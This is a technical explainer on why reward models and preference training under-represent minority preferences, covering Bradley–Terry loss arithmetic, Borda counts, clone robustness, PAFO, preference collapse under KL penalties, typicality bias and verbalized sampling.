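Even the better systems made mistakes with numbers. With GPT-5, Lumer and Paul's system scored 69% on numerical questions, compared with at least 87% on questions about labels, users and comparisons. They attribute the lower score to strict scoring of near misses, but a near miss still means there was an error before or during the addition. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, which divides a list among agents that each see at most 8K tokens, errors in labelling and in merging the partial results compounded as lists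 grew. Ehrlich and Blackman recommend doing the final count in ordinary code, which would at least prevent the merging errors.

Tools can also lower a model's score. The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. Players may discuss one spell for many turns or return to it much later, so it is hard to tell where one event ends and another begins. A chat history would have the same problem, unlike a log of plays or purchases.

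### What exact counts would fix

A music service doesn't need any of these agents. It already logs every play and usually has a genre for each track, so a short program can calculate the shares and put them in the prompt. The model then only has to turn "44 of 98 plays" into words. The program should use the full history, because a system that passes on only a few videos from each cluster loses the counts. Calculating the counts in advance would also help when a model has to report how many people hold each opinion.

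If entries have no labels, a model can label them one at a time and a program can add up the results. But even if the program adds correctly, labelling errors can make the count for a rare category badly wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 viewings are chess, and the model labels both chess and other videos with 98% accuracy. It would correctly label nearly all 20 chess videos, but also mislabel about 20 of the other 980 as chess, giving a count of about 39, nearly double the true number. For a category with 600 viewings, the same error rates would give a count of 596.

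Supplying counts would also help to separate failed counting from learned preference. A researcher could give the same model the same history with and without a table of shares. Any distortion that remained with the table would need an explanation other than failed counting. None of the studies above made that comparison, so they don't show how much of the distortion in profiles comes from counting.

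The Deezer profiles suggest that poor counting is not the whole cause. When DeepSeek-R1 gave one listener's rap and rock equal weight, the prompt had already stated the play count of the single track behind each genre, so the model had nothing to add up. Exact counts would not have corrected that mistake, and they can't determine whether Latin music should be its own category or stop a model from writing the kind of profile its training rewarded.

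## Why does a reward model learn common preferences better than rare ones?

A reward model learns what to reward from a pile of comparisons in which some preferences turn up far more often than others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how such training combines people's judgements, write its loss as a plain sum over those comparisons:

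L = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The training loss is a sum of Bradley–Terry losses, one for each comparison, and each has the same form whoever made the choice. If one preference decides 800 comparisons and another decides 200, the first contributes four times as many terms to the sum.

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare two profiles of the video viewer. Profile A mentions only cooking and football, while profile B adds some travel and the occasional chess video. If 800 raters choose A and 200 choose B, and g is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

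0.8 log(1 + e^−g) + 0.2 log(1 + e^g).

Each choice of A pushes the gap g up with a force of 1 − σ(g), and each choice of B pushes it down with a force of σ(g). When the scores are equal, both forces are 0.5, so the gap grows because A is chosen four times as often as B. As the gap grows, the model gives A a higher probability, so each choice of A pushes less and each choice of B pushes more. The total upward and downward forces balance when 0.8(1 − σ(g)) = 0.2σ(g), which gives σ(g) = 0.8 and g = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

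The model correctly predicts that a random rater will choose A 80% of the time, but it ranks A above B for everyone, which matches the 800 raters who chose A and is wrong for the 200 who chose B. The loss is 0.22 for each choice of A and 1.61 for each choice of B, whereas with equal scores it would be 0.69 for every choice. Collecting more data would not help, since 8,000 choices of A and 2,000 of B produce the same gap in scores.

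The gap depends on how many comparisons each group supplies, not how many people are in it, so preference support is a measure of data. If the people who prefer B are a fifth of users but supply only 5% of the comparisons, the gap grows to ln 19 ≈ 2.94. If they supply half, the gap falls to zero.

Developers sometimes discard minority votes before training starts. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the winner. In this example every label would then be A, and the loss would keep falling as the reward gap grew, until regularisation or the end of training stopped the growth. Training a policy against the reward model can turn even a gap of ln 4 into a near-certain preference for A, a problem known as preference collapse.

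A reward model can also get rare comparisons wrong when raters agree on every comparison. For example, a model might be able to respond to only one feature, the number of interests a profile mentions. In 90% of comparisons the user has a broad history, and every rater prefers the profile with one more interest. In the other 10% the user has a single hobby, and every rater prefers the profile with one fewer. The best fit adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points per interest for all users, so it prefers the wrong profile whenever the user has a single hobby.

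A real reward model uses many features, but it still scores every output with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. Other researchers have extended the result to richer models. The proof shows that such errors are possible but doesn't establish how often they happen.

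### How averaging loses strength of preference

With two answers, the fitted ranking follows the majority, but with three or more it can differ from both the majority preference and what would benefit people most. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of what they call hidden context. This is anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they followed or what mood they were in.

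With unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the fitted scores provably rank answers by their Borda count, which is named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to each of the candidates, counting a tie against itself as one half. Because of these assumptions, the result describes the target of training rather than what a particular model achieves.

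An example from their proof has three answers, a, b and c, which differ in how much they are worth to different people:

| Answer | Worth to each person | Average worth | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| b | 3 to 90%, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Answer a has by far the highest average worth, and 60% of people prefer it to b and to c. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these percentages, with c set to 0. Answer b scores highest because it beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time. The scores predict that a beats b 46% of the time, although the true figure is 60%.

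The comparisons don't record how much more people like a than b or c. If a were worth 3.1 to its supporters instead of 10, they would still prefer it to b and c, and every comparison would come out the same. Its average worth would drop to 1.86, the lowest of the three, but the fitted scores would not change.

The researchers give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. If 80% of the users have high incomes and would slightly prefer something else, the reward model ranks the grant information low, even though that information could decide whether some of the other 20% go to college. A profile could lose a small but treasured interest in the same way if most raters found it a minor distraction and a few cared about it a lot.

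Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that averaging does no harm when the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average worth. The two rankings can differ when people disagree more about some answers than about others, which is likely for anything that appeals to a minority. Even then, giving intense preferences little weight has some merit, since the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

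Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that populations with opposite average preferences can produce identical comparison data, so analysing the same comparisons differently cannot solve the problem in general. Asking each person for more comparisons can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, in some simplified models, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences.

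A developer can at least find out where people disagree by training a reward model to output a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of it so that the prompt did not reveal which standard applied. In one version of the method, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness data alone, 77% on harmlessness data alone, and only 53% on both.

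They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range and tested the models on 187 pairs of a safe and a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs, while the best version of the new method did so in 13.4%. Scoring by the bottom of the range suits safety, where one serious objection should count. But it would penalise answers that suit minority tastes, because an answer that a few people love and most dislike has a wide range and so a low bottom end.

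### Near-copies of an answer

A Borda count depends not only on people's preferences but also on which other answers are in the comparison set. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that adding a copy of one answer can change which of the other answers comes first.

In their example, 40% of people rank three answers a, b, c, another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. Everyone chooses with some randomness. These are the win rates, with the totals before and after the researchers add an exact copy of c:

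| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a second c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Answer a ranks above b at first, but adding a second c puts b ahead, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Most people prefer b to c and c to a, so the second c adds a comparison that b usually wins and one that a usually loses.

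Developers can merge exact copies before training, but language models produce many answers that say the same thing in slightly different words. If a language model writes ten versions of "loves cooking and follows football" for every profile that mentions chess, the reward model's scores will partly reflect what the language model tends to write. This doesn't necessarily favour the common kind of answer. In the example with copies of c, the copies stay in last place and b gains.

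Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight w is the fraction of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. They multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both answers:

L_w = −Σ w(y₁) w(y₂) P(y₁ beats y₂) log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

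The first sum covers every ordered pair of candidates, and the second term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

Three answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last one is added at (0.9,1), the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight drops to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the weights of the other two answers fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The researchers proved that a close enough copy has almost no effect on the scores, as long as people's preferences change smoothly from one text to a similar one.

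The researchers tested the ordinary and weighted losses on answers to one request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of rater, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward, but those focused on art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. The researchers built this example to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

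The weighting has two limits that matter for rare interests. First, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. "A keen chess player" and "an occasional chess player" may be close by that measure, even though a proportionate profile has to distinguish them. Second, the weighting corrects for having many similar answers, but not for the imbalance among people. When only profiles A and B are compared, a choice of A and a choice of B carry the same pair of weights, so the fitted gap stays at about ln 4.

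### Training on each group separately

If the reward model's input identifies whose preference it is predicting, the model can produce a separate ranking for the 200 raters who prefer profile B. Zhao and colleagues found that this is often not enough.

The researchers used two datasets with simulated users. In Personal-LLM, 100 users each have their own mixture of ten existing reward models, and each chooses between the answers that their mixture scores highest and lowest. The researchers measured a user's support by how often the other 99 would have made the same choices, and called the 15% of users with the least support the minority. In DSP, 500 users each prefer one of five styles of answer. Of these users, 60% prefer the academic style and 25% the business style. The literary, entertainment and plain styles are preferred by 5% each, and these three groups form the minority. Every user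 supplies 20 comparisons, so a group's share of the users is also its share of the data.

Their method, PAFO, has three steps. First, they train a reward model on everybody's comparisons, giving it a learned code for each user and examples of answers the user liked before. Because the majority dominates the data, this model is the majority's specialist. Next, they train copies of it further on minority data to get a specialist for each minority group. Finally, they distil the specialists into one model, which means training it to reproduce their outputs.

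The combined model starts as a copy of one minority specialist and trains on the whole dataset. For every comparison, it learns to match the probability that the specialist for that user's group would give. If the literary specialist scores a poem two points above an essay, the target for that literary user is σ(2), or 88%. The full loss is

L = α · L_BT + (1 − α) · L_distil,

where L_BT is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, L_distil measures the mismatch with the specialists, and α sets the balance. The researchers need to know each user's group during training but not when the finished model is in use.

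All the reward models in the comparison predict which of two answers a user will prefer, so guessing would score 50%:

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL (personalised) | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
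| P-RLHF, minority weighted up | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Further training on minority data only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

The ordinary model did much worse than guessing for the DSP minority, as we would expect from the 80/20 case. It learned the majority's preference and applied it to people who hold the opposite one. A literary user's rejected answer is in the academic or business style half the time. A reward model that always ranked those two styles first and guessed on the rest would be right 25% of the time, which is close to the 31.5% in the table.

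Two of the three personalised methods, VPL and GPO, did no better for minorities overall, and on Personal-LLM they did worse. A model given information about the user may not learn to use it when most of the data reflect the majority's preferences.

In the bottom row, continued training on the minority's own comparisons raised accuracy for the DSP minority from 69.7% to 82.7%. Those comparisons were already in the mixed dataset, so the model had not learned all it could from them. This is the most direct evidence here that the mix of data causes the gap, because the starting model is the same and only the later training data differ. However, the specialised model was of little use to anyone else, as its accuracy for the DSP majority fell to 49.4%.

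PAFO keeps part of the specialist's gain without that loss. The choice of teacher for each user seems to matter most. With the majority's model as the only teacher, minority accuracy was 71.3% on Personal-LLM and 69.6% on DSP, almost the same as for P-RLHF.

Some of the differences in the table are small. The Personal-LLM minority is 15 users with 20 test comparisons each. PAFO got 225 of those 300 comparisons right and simple reweighting got 220, a difference that could easily be chance. PAFO's advantage over reweighting is clearer for the DSP majority, where reweighting lost two points compared with P-RLHF and PAFO lost none.

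PAFO also leaves a gap of 16 points between the two groups on Personal-LLM. In the ordinary model, a user whose choices had ten points more agreement from others could expect accuracy about 7.7 points higher. PAFO cut that to 4.2 points, so support still matters. The method costs more to train, since it needs several specialists before the final model, and someone has to sort the users into groups first. Real people may not fall into groups as neatly as simulated users with five fixed tastes, and their tastes change. (Another approach gives the reward model a written summary of the user in place of a learned code.)

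### Weighting rare preferences more heavily

The simplest remedy is to give each minority comparison more weight. If each choice of profile B has weight w, the fitted gap becomes ln(4/w). Inverse-frequency weighting divides each group's terms by the group's share of the data. With an 80/20 split, w is 4, so the gap is zero and the model scores A and B equally. A higher weight would reverse the ranking, making it wrong for the 800 instead of the 200. As long as everyone shares one score, no weight can make the ranking right for both groups.

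Giving minority users extra weight is more useful when the model can tell users apart, because the weight then encourages it to learn a distinction it would otherwise neglect. Zhao and colleagues tried weights of only 1.1 to 1.3, and even these raised minority accuracy by about three points on both datasets. Full inverse-frequency weights would be far larger. In DSP, for example, a literary user would count 12 times as much as an academic one. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about how well full inverse-frequency weighting works, or how much it would lower majority accuracy.

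Large weights also make the estimate less precise. With a weight of 4 on the 200 choices of B, the 1,000 comparisons give an estimate about as precise as 640 equally weighted ones would. Large weights amplify mistakes as well, since one careless click by a literary user would count as much as 12 by academic users. Like PAFO, weighting by group requires the developer to know who belongs to which group.

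### Sharing the output in proportion

Another approach is to vary the answers, because one answer can't suit everybody. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a policy to give each answer about as often as people would choose it first. With profiles A and B, the policy would write A 80% of the time and B 20%.

When there are more than two answers, comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people would put each one first, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is answer a will choose it against every rival, so the share of such people can't exceed a's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and give each answer a probability of

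π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / Σ uⱼ.

In the earlier example with answers worth 10, 3 and 2, the limits for a, b and c are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 55%, 36% and 9%. The true shares of first choices are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the method comes close without using information about who the raters are. It also ranks a above b, unlike the Borda count.

The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary reward-based training produced a policy that always chose the same film, which people preferred to a randomly chosen one 78% of the time. They preferred the proportional policy's choices 60% of the time, but that policy gave every film at least 49% of the probability that its share of supporters would justify. Adjusting a setting called β moves the policy gradually from one behaviour to the other.

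The results with language models were more mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions about favourite colours, using simulated preferences. Its answers beat the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% after DPO, and the worst-served group still got only 9% of its fair share. In a test with different styles of answer, the win rate was much closer to DPO's (84.0% against 84.8%), and the worst-served group's portion rose from 38% of its fair share to 50%. GPT-4.1 compared the answers in that test and sorted them into groups, which added noise.

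The method takes about as much computing as training with a separate reward model, and more than DPO. Kim and colleagues also define a fair share by first choices alone, although the win rates used in their formula still depend on lower rankings. Suppose half the people rank a first, half rank c first, and everyone ranks b second. All three limits are then 0.5, so b gets a third of the output even though nobody ranks it first.

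A further problem with profiles is that the policy doesn't know which readers prefer B, so each reader gets a random draw. Readers get B one time in five, whichever profile they prefer. Overall, 68% of readers would get the profile they prefer, compared with 80% if everyone got A. A profile describes one person, and a reader would probably rather have their own preference met than get a random draw, though the draw may be a fair way to represent a population.

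### Do reward models prefer common words?

Besides people's preferences and the set of answers, the imbalance could also come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model, which was trained on text in which some words appear millions of times more often than others. Christian and colleagues looked for such an effect in ten finished reward models, using the one-word test from the first section.

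The models' vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. For the tokens that were English words, the researchers used a regression to estimate how a word's score changed with the logarithm of its frequency in written and spoken English.

They then added people's ratings of each word's emotional value to the regression, to separate the frequency of a word like "love" from its pleasantness. With that control, fewer models clearly favoured common words for the "best" and "greatest" thing ever, but one more model did so for the "worst". The increase for "worst" makes sense if pleasant words are common, because they are poor answers to that question and would have hidden part of the frequency effect.

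The drop from ten models to two for "best" is a reason for caution, because "best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing and the models scored words very similarly for both. The ten models are also not fully independent. They come from five developers and all build on versions of Llama 3 or Gemma 2, so a quirk of one base model could be counted several times.

There are exceptions. One of the smallest models gave "sonder" one of its highest scores for the "greatest thing". A writer coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. A rare word can evidently score very well if its meaning fits the question.

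The researchers' suspicion that this preference comes from pretraining has some indirect support: reward models built on the same base model ranked words slightly more alike than their positions on a public leaderboard would predict. This shows that some tendencies carry over from the base model, but the preference for common words may not be one of them. A direct test would be to train reward models on the same comparisons, starting from base models that had seen certain words more or less often.

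Even a firm result for single words would not show how a reward model scores a profile. "Football" may score higher than "bell-ringing" as a one-word answer, but in a profile the rest of the sentence also affects the score, as does the user's history if the model receives it. This study did not compare two profiles that differed only in whether the main hobby was common or rare.

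## How does optimising against a reward enlarge differences in frequency?

Even a reward model that has learned people's preferences exactly can train a policy whose outputs are more lopsided than those preferences. The policy's final mix of outputs depends on the reward model's scores, the KL penalty, and how often the reference model already produced each output.

### The policy that earns the most

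For a single prompt, the policy's average earnings are

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where the sum covers every possible output y. To find the policy that earns the most, write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and combine the logarithms:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

Dividing π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) by its total over all outputs, Z, turns it into a set of probabilities, π*. The earnings are then −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. The policy cannot change Z, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore the one that DPO relies on:

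π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The first term, π_ref(y), is how often the reference model produces the output. The second term multiplies that frequency according to the reward. One extra point of reward multiplies it by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1, before dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take profiles A and B again, and suppose that raters prefer A, the one without travel and chess, 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Suppose also that the reference model already writes A nine times out of ten. With β at 1, the odds of A are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, which is a share of 93%. With β at 0.5, the factor of 1.5 is squared and A's share is 95%. With β at 0.1, it is raised to the tenth power, which makes it 58, and A's share is 99.8%. The table adds two other starting points:

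| A's share in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

Only an even start with β at 1 reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. A's lead in Bradley–Terry reward is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so a β of 1 multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds, and an even start leaves those unchanged. From a 90% start, no value of β can bring A down to 60%, because the reward always multiplies A's odds by more than 1. The bottom row has the opposite problem, because a strong penalty keeps A at 14% even though most raters prefer it.

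The same arithmetic works for groups of outputs. If all wordings of A have the same score and all wordings of B share a different score, the table shows the total share of each group.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for a policy that almost entirely disregards minority preferences. They trace it to the reference model. For example, if the reference model produces profile B in only 1% of its outputs, a policy trained with β = 1 produces it in 0.7%, even though 40% of raters prefer it.

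Such imbalances seem to be common between individual texts. Xiao and colleagues drew two random responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference version of Llama-2-7B. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less probable. This effect of length probably exaggerates the imbalance between ideas, since a longer response can usually be worded in many more ways.

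Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes collapse or prevents it. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say that the policy collapses without the penalty, so that a 51/49 split among raters produces a policy that always gives the majority's answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as only opposing it. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that the policy ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

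The formula allows for both causes. Lowering β moves every row of the table towards 100%, which is the effect of maximising reward. Raising β only moves the policy back towards the reference model's shares, which may themselves be lopsided. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. In the top row, for example, profile B keeps a probability of 0.2% when β is 0.1.

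### Removing the reference model's influence

The proof starts by splitting the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more outputs. The other part is higher when the policy favours outputs that the reference model finds probable. Preference matching, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps the entropy and drops the other part, so the policy earns

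r(y) − log π(y).

The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). In the example, the split is 60/40 whatever the reference model's shares were. The researchers derived this term by asking which penalties on π would always lead to that policy. This condition gave them a differential equation whose solutions all have the form −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect which policy is best, so −log π is in effect the only choice.

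Without the reference model, however, nothing keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on, and almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. When the researchers trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step) was about 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. They therefore applied the new term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

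They tested this version on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons. They measured how far the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses were from the reward model's preferences, with zero meaning a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B with β at 1, the distance was 2.23 after ordinary training and 1.57 with preference matching, a reduction of 29%. For OPT-1.3B, the distance fell by 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68. With β at 0.1, the best setting for Llama reduced the distance by only 13%.

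The experiment compares two kinds of preference training, so it doesn't measure what preference training does to an untrained model. The distances are measured to the reward model's preferences, not directly to people's, so if the reward model gives too little weight to a minority's preferences, the trained model would too. The Llama responses with the 29% reduction were also more than twice as long as those from ordinary training. Their average entropy was lower, at 0.79 against 1.05, so a closer match to the reward model didn't mean more variety by that measure.

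Later methods keep some of the reference model's influence. One, published by Slocum and colleagues in 2025 and described in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), gives the two parts of the penalty separate weights, a for the entropy and b for the reference part. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a). Ordinary training sets both weights to β, and preference matching sets a to 1 and b to 0. In the 90/10 example, setting a to 1 and b to 0.5 gives profile A 82%. Another approach, DivPO, changes the training data by selecting examples to preserve good but rare responses, as described in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

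### When raters prefer familiar text

The reward can also reflect the reference model's frequencies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to choose the more familiar of two equally good answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have encountered before and trust text that is easy to process.

To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to estimate how predictable each response was per token, and fitted the formula

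r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, both clearly above zero. If two answers are equally correct and one is more predictable by one natural-log unit per token, an α of 0.57 means that it wins 64% of the time. Equal correctness does not guarantee equal quality, though, and a clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful.

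Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

exp(r(y)/β) = exp(r_true(y)/β) · π_ref(y)^(α/β).

The policy already contains π_ref(y) once, so the exponents add up:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the policy's shares are proportional to the reference shares raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and reference shares of 70%, 20% and 10% become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which rescale to about 91%, 7% and 2%. The rarest answer loses about four fifths of its share, even though no rater thought it was worse.

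The exponent applies to individual texts, so the number of wordings an idea has also matters. Suppose one profile has a share of 20% in a single wording, and another has the same total share spread over ten wordings of 2% each. Squaring each wording's share and adding the results gives 0.04 for the first profile and 0.004 for the second, so the second ends up ten times rarer.

The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so α has to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before it goes into the formula. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 becomes 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be 1.06, and shares of 70/20/10 would become about 72/19/9. For a one-token answer, the exponent would be 6.7, enough to remove nearly everything but the most common answer. On this reading, typicality bias could severely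 reduce the variety of short answers, such as one-word genre labels, but would affect a paragraph much less.

Preference matching would not remove this bias. It drops the reference model from the penalty, but a reward model trained on biased choices still contains the term α log π_ref(y).

### At which stage does variety fall?

If preference data were the main cause, most of the loss should occur during preference training. Three studies followed models through successive stages of training, so the same model can be compared directly before and after preference training.

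Zhang and colleagues asked versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems, and measured how much the continuations differed from one another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked versions of OLMo-2, another open model, to pick options with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They compared 200 picks with the target using total variation distance, the fraction of probability that would have to move for the two to match. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr write very short stories, and measured how improbable each token was under an unrelated base model.

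| Study and model | Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Tulu 3 | Variety of poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Jang and colleagues, OLMo-2 | Distance from target | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini, OLMo-2 | Surprise, relative to base | 0 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini, Zephyr | Surprise, relative to base | 0 | −24.9% | −24.0% |

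Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, accounts for much of the change. In the poems, it reduced variety by more than twice as many percentage points as DPO did, although each stage roughly halved the variety that remained. In the sampling task, the two stages worsened the results by about the same amount. In the stories, nearly all of the drop in surprise happened before DPO. Jang and colleagues also found the problem in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe fine-tuning it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The distance from the target was 0.20 for the base model and 0.45 for the instruction-tuned one.

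More training does not necessarily cause the problem. A coding model made by further pretraining Qwen2.5 on trillions of tokens scored 0.17 in the sampling task, close to its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training made the models prefer predictable text. Each version judged which story was better in 200 pairs written by the other model family. Trained versions preferred the more predictable story hardly more than their base models did. The estimated increase was always below one percentage point, but with only ten writing prompts, the data cannot rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The study therefore gives no sign that DPO passed a strong typicality bias on to these models as judges. It did not test human raters or separate reward models, so it does not contradict the HelpSteer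 result.

### Asking for the whole distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. A user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution, it should give a varied set with plausible probabilities.

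In poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. After DPO, Tulu 3's poems had a variety of about 30%, compared with 10.8% for direct requests, which is about two thirds of the base model's 45.4%. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
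|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for probabilities added little to the gain from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possible ones when asked only to list them all and 87% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

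Outputs can become more varied without having the right proportions. Zhang and colleagues used the frequencies in pretraining text as their standard. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, its average probabilities came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas. That standard is sensible for "name a US state", but a profile should follow the user's history, since a user may often watch bell-ringing even though it is rare in text.

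### Describing a mix without being able to sample from it

Verbalized sampling relies on models being better at stating a distribution than at producing one over many separate answers. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked for the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 for separate choices and 0.03 for stated distributions.

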